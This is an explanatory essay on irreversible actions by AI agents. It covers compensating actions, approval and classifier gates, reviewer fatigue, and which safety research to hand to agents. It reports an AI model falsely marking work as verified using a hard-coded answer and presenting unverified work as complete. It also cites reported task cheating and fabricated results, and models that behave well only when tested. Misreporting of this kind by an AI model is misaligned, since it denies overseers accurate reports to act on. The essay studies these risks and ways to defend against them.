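When an agent can't reverse an action, it can sometimes offset it with a second one, such as a refund for a payment. The idea comes from database research. According to *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026), a "saga" splits a long operation into small steps and pairs each with a compensating action. If a later step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps, usually in reverse order. Suppose an agent reserves storage, uploads images and starts a training run, then finds that it uploaded the wrong images. It should cancel the run, delete the upload and release the storage, in that order, so the run doesn't continue with missing data.

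A compensating action rarely restores the earlier state completely. Li counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate because the customer was still charged twice. Sending and publishing are harder to offset because the sender cannot control what other people have read or copied.

| Action | Compensating action | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Start a training run | Cancel it | The GPU-hours already used |
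| Upload weights to a private folder | Delete them | Nothing, if nobody has downloaded them |
| Publish weights | Withdraw them | Other people's copies |
| Email a wrong accuracy figure | Send a correction | Decisions based on the first email |
| Score candidate models on the test images | None | Knowledge of the scores |

Compensating for an error also requires knowing exactly what happened. In three of the recoveries that Trofimov and Novikov examined, the agent emptied a shopping cart that the user had filled before the run began. A research agent cleaning up after a failed experiment could similarly delete someone else's checkpoints unless it works from a list of the files it created.

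To make more actions reversible, *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes that outside systems provide a way to undo all the effects of an agent's task. It also raises the possibility of tentative changes that expire unless someone confirms them. A project can already do something similar by having the agent save emails as drafts and upload weights privately, leaving a person to send or publish them.

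### Approval before irreversible steps

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends sorting actions in advance by whether a second action could offset them fully, partly or not at all. Actions that cannot be offset need explicit authorisation.

Many coding agents have instructions to ask before taking actions that are hard to reverse. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) publishes the full instructions for OpenDev, an open-source agent. They tell the agent to "consider the reversibility and blast radius of actions", where blast radius means how far the damage could spread. The agent may edit files and run tests freely, but it must ask before deleting files, killing processes, removing software packages, sharing code or sending messages. Approval for one action does not extend to others, and the agent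 must not use a destructive action as a shortcut around an obstacle.

These instructions cover typical software work and leave out two of the main risks in research: reading a held-out test set and starting a run that would use compute reserved for the final one. A laboratory would have to add both. Bui found that agents drifted away from their instructions in sessions with more than 15 tool calls, so OpenDev repeats the relevant instruction when it applies. Separate software also blocks some commands whatever the agent decides.

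A policy gate is a program that checks each action before it runs and decides whether to allow it, block it or ask a person. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) tested 24 models for this job. Most were decision models, which answer fixed questions with probabilities and generate no text. The models judged synthetic agent actions against rules such as "permanently deletes data". Beno works at Agent Approve, which is developing such a gate, and chose Jev 1.14 as the gate's main model.

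| Jev 1.14 | One-sentence rules | Rules with examples and counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Rule violations detected | 89.3% | 98.2% |
| Hazardous actions missed entirely | 3.1% | 1.3% |
| Harmless actions interrupted | 30.6% | 4.8% |

A counterexample is an action that looks like a violation but isn't one, such as moving a file to the trash instead of deleting it. Adding examples and counterexamples raised detection for all 23 models in the main comparison. Seven models then detected more than 98% of violations, while the weakest detected 70%. Jev took about an eighth of a second per action and cost 46 cents per thousand actions. In a later test on new scenarios, it detected 95.6% of violations and interrupted four of 60 harmless actions.

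Language models wrote and labelled all of Beno's test cases, so accuracy on real work could be lower. When Beno cut off very long actions after the first 16 kilobytes, most models detected far fewer violations, so a gate should check the whole script before letting it run.

### When a gate pays

Let p be the chance that an action would do irreversible damage, L the cost of that damage, m the chance that the gate misses it, and v the chance that the reviewer refuses a harmful action when asked. Let f be the chance that the gate interrupts a harmless action and c the cost of each interruption. If harmful actions are rare, the gate pays when

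p(1 − m)vL > fc.

Suppose the agent in the classifier project takes 1,000 actions, each with a one in 10,000 chance of destroying the only training images. Replacing them would cost \$20,000, and each interruption takes \$5 worth of a researcher's time. The table uses the miss and interruption rates that Beno measured for Jev.

| Gate | Interruptions | Their cost | Expected damage it could prevent | Refusal rate needed to break even |
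|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about every action | 1,000 | \$5,000 | \$2,000 | Can't break even |
| One-sentence rules | 306 | \$1,530 | \$1,938 | 79% |
| Rules with examples | 48 | \$240 | \$1,974 | 12% |

The two sets of rules could prevent almost the same amount of damage. They differ mainly in the number of false alarms, so the gate with one-sentence rules is worthwhile only if the reviewer refuses at least 79% of the harmful actions the gate flags.

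If a protected backup cuts the cost of restoring the images from \$20,000 to \$50, even the better gate prevents only about \$5 of damage for \$240 of interruptions. It therefore makes sense to use rollback and backups wherever they work and save approval for the steps they can't reverse.

Interruptions can waste compute as well as a researcher's time. If an agent reserves eight GPUs and then waits ten hours overnight for an answer, it uses up 80 GPU-hours, so it should ask before reserving them.

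### Do people approve by habit?

Approval works only if the reviewer pays attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so this figure alone is weak evidence of inattention. Hyrax describes stronger evidence in an article on the same change. In a test, human testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automatic classifier stopped 89%. The human rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic used its data to argue for making its own automatic review the default, so an independent test would be more convincing.

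At a refusal rate of 13.6%, the better gate in the example barely breaks even. For the agent with q = 0.02 and u = 0.1, a gate covering every kind of irreversible error would raise the limit over 100 steps only from 82% to 84% at this refusal rate, compared with 99.7% with a perfect reviewer.

One option is to request approval less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who gets five requests with one who has reached the three-hundredth, and argues that a system that sends more requests can produce a worse outcome. Fewer requests also make it less tempting to turn off the prompts.

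Better approval prompts may help too. Zhong and colleagues point out that a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, although the script could do anything. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in current products show a raw command like this. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should show whether the user could recover from the action. For the classifier project, a prompt that says "delete the only copy of the best checkpoint; retraining takes 100 GPU-hours, and 50 remain" would be much harder to approve by reflex than one that shows a file path. People also seem to read plans more carefully than single commands. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of plans.

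An automatic classifier avoids the problem of reviewer fatigue, but it can do harm by blocking too many actions. In the MettleBench experiment, a monitor running on a small model blocked any action it classified as unsafe or failed to classify. This cut GPT-5.4's success rate from 62% to 34%. It is therefore safer to use a classifier to select actions for a person to review, and to have it block only clear violations.

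A second objection is that safeguards make people careless. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites a finding by Anthropic that greater autonomy gives users an incentive to supervise less. It also cites evidence that experienced users approve more actions automatically but interrupt their agents more often, which suggests that they supervise differently rather than stopping.

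With u = 0.1 and R = 0.9, 19% of errors do lasting harm. If rollback halves both the irreversible share (u) and the miss rate (1 − R), that falls to just under 10%. Carelessness would then have to raise the error rate from 2% to about 3.9% to cancel the benefit. To notice such a rise, the project can log every rollback and the GPU-hours lost with it, and deduct those hours from the exploration budget.

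## How to decide which safety research to hand to AI agents

If the image-classifier project fails, the only harm is that the client gets a worse classifier or none. Errors in safety research can do more harm because developers act on its results. A laboratory deciding whether to release a new model relies on experiments that test, for example, whether the model deceives its users or helps with attacks. If an experiment wrongly indicates that the model is safe, the laboratory may release a dangerous system.

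AI agents already do much of the research at the companies that build them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Dunya News' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that AI collaborated on over 90% of the research. The 26% figure is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. It also covers all research and development, so it doesn't show how much of the safety work Claude led. Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

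### High scores from free retries

Laboratories often use benchmark scores to judge whether an agent is ready for a job. These scores overstate the agent's fitness if the benchmark allowed retries and the job allows only one attempt. For example, an agent with a 60% chance of success on each independent attempt would score about 97% on a benchmark that counts the best of four attempts.

Allowing retries in a benchmark can even rank a worse agent first for work that allows only one attempt. Suppose a predictable agent solves the same 70% of tasks on every attempt and never solves the rest, while an erratic agent has a 45% chance on every attempt at every task. If the benchmark counts the best of four attempts, the erratic agent scores 91% and the predictable one 70%. For work that allows one attempt, the laboratory should choose the predictable agent, because its success rate is 70% rather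 than 45%.

Many benchmarks also reward guessing. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian point out that in the database tasks of AgentBench, an agent that correctly guesses a missing record number scores the same as one that checked it. They also cite a finding that graders of web-browsing agents gave zero points both to an agent that declined to continue and to one that leaked a user's credit card. Guessing makes sense when a wrong guess has no consequences, but it is dangerous when an agent handles the only copy of an evaluation.

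The argument is weaker against benchmarks that report single attempts, but even those usually let the agent retry individual steps and rebuild the environment afterwards. A laboratory can get a more useful score by counting only first attempts and penalizing irreversible damage more than an unfinished task.

### Wrong conclusions that people act on

Joe Carlsmith (2025) argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that mistakes can be harder to recover from in alignment research than in capabilities research. If a mistake ruins a training run in capabilities research, which makes AI systems more capable, the developers can try again. A mistake in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, may end up in a safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough to use. The developers may then get no second try, or get one only after serious harm.

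This argument has three premises: the research contains an error, nobody finds the error before making the decision that depends on the research, and nobody can fully reverse that decision. A wrong safety conclusion is recoverable until someone acts on it, and repeating the experiment may be enough to correct it.

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute make the strongest recent case for the second premise. Their argument doesn't assume that agents sabotage research on purpose. They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts agree on what counts as correct, from fuzzy tasks, such as judging what a paper's results imply. Some fuzzy tasks are easy for people to check, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. In others, human judgment is systematically wrong, and alignment research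 depends on many tasks of this kind. Researchers can't safely give a model a real chance to cause a catastrophe, so they test it in milder situations and have to judge what the results mean for the dangerous ones.

In most sciences, later work corrects such misjudgments. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the ether, and they gave up the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Their mistake did little harm in the decades it took to correct, but an AI laboratory that is too optimistic about a model may deploy it before anyone finds the mistake.

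Bowkis and colleagues also argue that people can draw wrong conclusions from sound studies by combining them incorrectly. Suppose ten papers each have a 10% chance of missing a danger. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. If the papers share an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all ten would miss the danger if it were, that chance is at least 5%. Copies of one AI model share weights and training data, so their papers may share such assumptions without anyone noticing.

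### A check that never happened

The research draft that GPT-5.6 Sol falsely marked as verified shows how an error can look like a correct result. Its script had the expected answer written into it, so a reader who checked the result against that answer would have found a perfect match. The problem emerged only after someone challenged the model and it checked the script again.

Correcting an internal draft takes minutes. If the same false statement had been in a safety case and led the laboratory to release a model, correcting the text would not have undone the release. The example doesn't show how often such false statements occur. OpenAI reports other instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results, but describes the absolute rates as low. It suspects that the model's greater persistence at the highest reasoning efforts is part of the cause, and it advises users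 to supervise long coding tasks.

A monitor that reads only the model's reasoning can miss a false report. OpenAI tested whether a monitor could detect misbehaviour from GPT-5.6 Sol's written reasoning alone. In some tasks with broken tools or impossible requirements, the model recognised the problem in its reasoning and planned to disclose it, but then presented unverified work as complete in its final answer. A monitor therefore needs to compare the reasoning, the final report and the logs of what ran.

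### More steps, more irreversible errors

A small irreversible share can still produce many irreversible errors if agents take enough steps. With N steps, an error rate q and an irreversible share u, the expected number is

N × q × u.

The table compares an imaginary human research team with agents that take a hundred times as many steps and make errors half as often. The last row adds software that blocks 90% of irreversible errors. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested software that pauses an agent when it lacks necessary information, confirmation or permission. The software blocked 87.5–91% of hazardous actions across 144 scenarios.

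| Who does the research | Steps a year | q | u | Irreversible errors a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human team | 20,000 | 1% | 0.5% | 1 |
| Agents | 2,000,000 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 50 |
| Agents with blocking software | 2,000,000 | 0.5% | 0.05% | 5 |

The agents are more careful than the people at every step, yet they make fifty times as many irreversible errors. Even with the blocking software, the chance of a year without an irreversible error is under 1% if the errors are independent. To match the human team's total, the agents' q × u would have to be a hundredth of the human team's q × u.

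This comparison is unfair to the agents in one respect, because they also produce far more research. If each irreversible error destroys one replaceable dataset, the laboratory should count errors per useful result, and by that measure the agents do better. It should count total errors when a single error could do enormous harm.

The most dangerous steps, such as releasing a model, also multiply more slowly than the rest. A laboratory that releases six models a year may still release six after automating its experiments, but each decision will rest on more evidence. If reviewers have 2,000 hours a year to check 1,000 results, they can spend two hours on each. With 100,000 results, they have 72 seconds for each. Automation therefore raises the risk of a bad release mostly by making errors in the evidence harder to find.

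### Where safety research allows only one attempt

Four steps in safety research deserve special protection.

The first is using a held-out safety evaluation. As with any held-out test set, the score becomes less reliable once it has influenced the choice of model. A safety measure also stops being an independent check once developers use it as a training target. Agents could also spoil an evaluation in ways a human reviewer wouldn't think to check. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file `scheming_test.py`, which tells the model under test that it is being tested for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of a hidden goal. The laboratory can correct this by renaming the file and testing a fresh copy of the model, but only if it hasn't already acted on the first result.

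Losing the records needed for an audit is harder to notice. In the false-verification case, the script survived, so the false claim could still be discovered. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 research systems and found that 83% release their code but only 38% release the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. Some developers may keep these records privately, but outside reviewers can't use them. Nobody can prove what a deleted log contained, so for safety work the laboratory should store the records before anyone reads the conclusion.

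Releasing a model's weights is irreversible because the laboratory can't recall other people's copies. When a model runs on OpenAI's own computers and users report ways around its safeguards, OpenAI reproduces the problem, fixes it and tests again. It could not force such a fix on someone who had downloaded the weights.

Finally, a laboratory may deploy a model after being wrongly assured that it is safe. This includes using the model internally, particularly if it helps to assess its successor. Suppose each generation's safety assessment has a 95% chance of being right, and one wrong assessment undermines all the later ones. After five generations, the chance that every assessment was right is only 77%. In a June 2026 report quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Anthropic raises a similar worry about AI systems that fully automate their own development.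 It warns that a few early alignment failures could compound, becoming more common and harder to understand, until people could no longer control them.

### Does alignment have to work on the first try?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety writer, holds the most pessimistic position. According to *AGI Ruin* (2022), "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". *Do we have a plan for the “first critical try” problem?* restates the argument in two parts. First, alignment must work the first time an AI system operates with enough intelligence that it would kill everyone if misaligned. Second, developers have to train and test their methods in safe conditions, so those methods must also work in dangerous conditions that are very different.

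This claim is compatible with any number of earlier experiments, because developers could repeat their tests for decades and still face one situation they had never been able to test. A comment in *A non review of If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* adds that gradual progress doesn't remove the problem, because at some point developers still pass from failures they can learn from to failures that kill them.

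Carlsmith questions parts of this argument. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), he ties the critical try to the first moment when AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried, and asks whether such a moment has to come. In his 2025 essay, he accepts that nobody can safely run the decisive test, but argues that prediction is still possible. For example, he can be confident that his acquaintance Bob wouldn't stab him with a butcher's knife, even if he has never handed Bob one. An AI system is harder to predict than Bob if it behaves well only because it expects a test, and Carlsmith considers this a crucial problem. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether research can show how a model will behave when it has dangerous options it never had in testing.

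A Lawfare review calls the central thesis of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* unproven, partly because nobody knows what will happen before the first superhuman AI system. By then, visible but survivable failures in weaker systems could teach developers a lot. Some researchers have already become more optimistic. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, though the article argues that some of the biggest problems remain.

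### Is most safety research repeatable?

Carlsmith argues that much alignment research can be repeated and checked. He sorts research by how people judge it. In some work, they check whether a single number improves. Other work resembles ordinary science, where researchers interpret experiments and test the interpretations with new ones. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, people have to judge the work without such tests. Carlsmith expects agents to do well at experimental alignment research, which is fast and often needs less computing power than capabilities research. Agents could then use experiments to find better ways to check conceptual work, for example by planting subtle mistakes in arguments and measuring whether people can find them with an AI system's help.

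The best recent evidence for this view comes from Anthropic, which in 2026 had agents develop training methods against ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' methods closed more of the gap between the starting model and perfect performance than ideas from experienced researchers did. Recovering from a bad method in this work takes one more training run. But Anthropic chose failures that it could measure, so the result provides little evidence about dangers that nobody can measure well yet.

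Most of what agents do outside safety research is also easy to undo. CFA UK summarises an Anthropic study which found that most agent actions on the company's public interface were low-risk and reversible, and that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the activity. This supports handing over most routine work, but a laboratory still has to sort its tasks to identify the few steps that are neither low-risk nor reversible.

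### Don't human researchers make mistakes too?

Bowkis and colleagues concede that human alignment research also contains undetected errors, but they worry that agents' errors will be harder for reviewers to spot. Training on human approval teaches agents to produce work that looks right to reviewers, so the errors that remain tend to be those that reviewers miss.

An agent can therefore make fewer errors than a person and still leave more behind. Suppose 5% of an agent's results are wrong and reviewers catch 30% of those errors, while 8% of a researcher's results are wrong and reviewers catch 70%. Then 3.5% of the agent's results are wrong and accepted, compared with 2.4% of the researcher's. In general, if e is the share of wrong results and c is the share of those that reviewers catch, the laboratory should compare

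e(1 − c)

for agents and people doing the same task.

Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect a low c for agents but don't measure it. They propose measuring it with an experiment in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with an agent's help. A laboratory would need to plant a fair number of errors to learn much. Even if reviewers found all 30 of 30 planted errors, their true catch rate could be as low as about 90%.

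### Can staged deployment restore second chances?

Developers can also avoid relying on a single decision. OpenAI describes iterative deployment as starting with conservative safeguards and adjusting them as it learns from real use. Before release, it replays past conversations with the new model to predict how often the model will misbehave. When OpenAI tried this on ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, whose real behaviour it already knew, the simulated and actual rates of misaligned behaviour differed by a factor of about 1.5 at the median. That is accurate enough to find common problems early, but replayed conversations can't show what a model would do with an opportunity that no earlier model had.

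Anthropic described another way to get second chances in a 2025 post on its Alignment Science Blog. Its researchers audit a model with many methods at once during development. If they find signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, undo as much of the final training as necessary and try again. If attempts keep failing in consistent ways, they change plans.

The probability that a model is well-aligned, given that it passed an audit, depends on how often training produces misaligned models. Suppose the audit passes every well-aligned model and one in ten misaligned models.

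| Share of training attempts that produce a misaligned model | Average attempts until one passes | Chance that the model that passes is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 9% |
| 90% | 5.3 | 47% |

A laboratory that keeps retrying will eventually produce a model that passes the audit, whether the model is safe or has a flaw the audit missed. A pass after many failed attempts is weak evidence of safety, because an unusually well-hidden flaw may be more likely than a safe model. The laboratory should therefore record every failed audit and decide in advance how many failures will make it change its method. Similarly, staged deployment restores a second chance only if the early stages reveal the failure while the laboratory can still withdraw the model.

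### Sorting tasks before handing them over

These arguments lead to different answers for different tasks. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* proposes basing how closely to monitor an agent on the stakes of its actions, whether they can be reversed, and what its design lets it do. For research, a laboratory should also ask how easily someone could check the result. It can sort each task in four steps.

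1. Stakes: name the decision that will use the result, and the worst outcome if the result is wrong and everyone believes it.
2. Reversibility: find the last moment when someone could still correct an error, and list anything that the task itself uses up.
3. Ease of checking: name the person or program that could show the result to be wrong, and plant some errors to measure how often they catch them.
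4. Delegation: let agents work alone if the stakes are low and errors are reversible. If the stakes are high but checking is easy, have someone independent check the work before anyone uses it, or before the agent takes an irreversible step. If the stakes are high and checking is hard, leave the conclusion to people.

The stakes of an action depend on how people will use its result, which may not be obvious from the action itself. Summarising content is usually low-stakes, and Partnership on AI lists it that way. But if a committee will decide on a release after reading only an agent's summary of the safety evidence, an omission could do more harm than a deleted file.

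The table applies the procedure to four tasks. An ablation is an experiment that removes one component of a system to find out what it contributes.

| Task | Stakes | Reversible? | Easy to check? | Who should do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run an ablation | Low | Yes, if compute remains | Yes, by repeating it | An agent, with spot checks |
| Score the final model on a held-out safety evaluation | High | No | Yes, if a program calculates the score | An agent prepares it, and a separate program runs it once |
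| Combine the evidence into a safety assessment | High | Yes, until someone acts on it | No | Agents collect and criticise evidence, and people write the conclusion |
| Approve a release | High | No for published weights, partly for a hosted model | No | Named people, with agents looking for reasons to stop |

An agent can run an ablation several times with different random seeds and report all the results. If someone later wants to cite the ablation in a safety case, an error would matter more, so another person or a different model should first repeat it from the stored code.

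The agent can write the scoring program for the held-out evaluation and test it on practice questions. A researcher then reads the program and tries it on a model with known weaknesses. The agent never sees the real questions, and the scoring program accepts only one final model. The researcher delegates nearly all of the work, but the agent can't repeat the irreversible step of scoring a model on the real questions.

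Combining evidence is the hardest task to decide whether to hand over, because agents could save people a lot of reading. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent replace many papers with a few new experiments whose results alone would be enough to predict the original papers' conclusions. Reviewers could then check a small number of results closely. They should also list the assumptions that several results share and ask what would follow if each were false. People can hand over more of this task once tests with planted errors show that fewer mistakes get past reviewers when agents do it.

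A laboratory can safely give AI agents more freedom to argue against releasing a model than for it. A false alarm delays the release while people investigate, but the laboratory can still release the model later. The people who approve the release should see the agents' objections in full, along with the number of failed audits. They should also write down in advance which observations would make them withdraw the model, and host it on the laboratory's own computers for a trial period before they consider publishing the weights.
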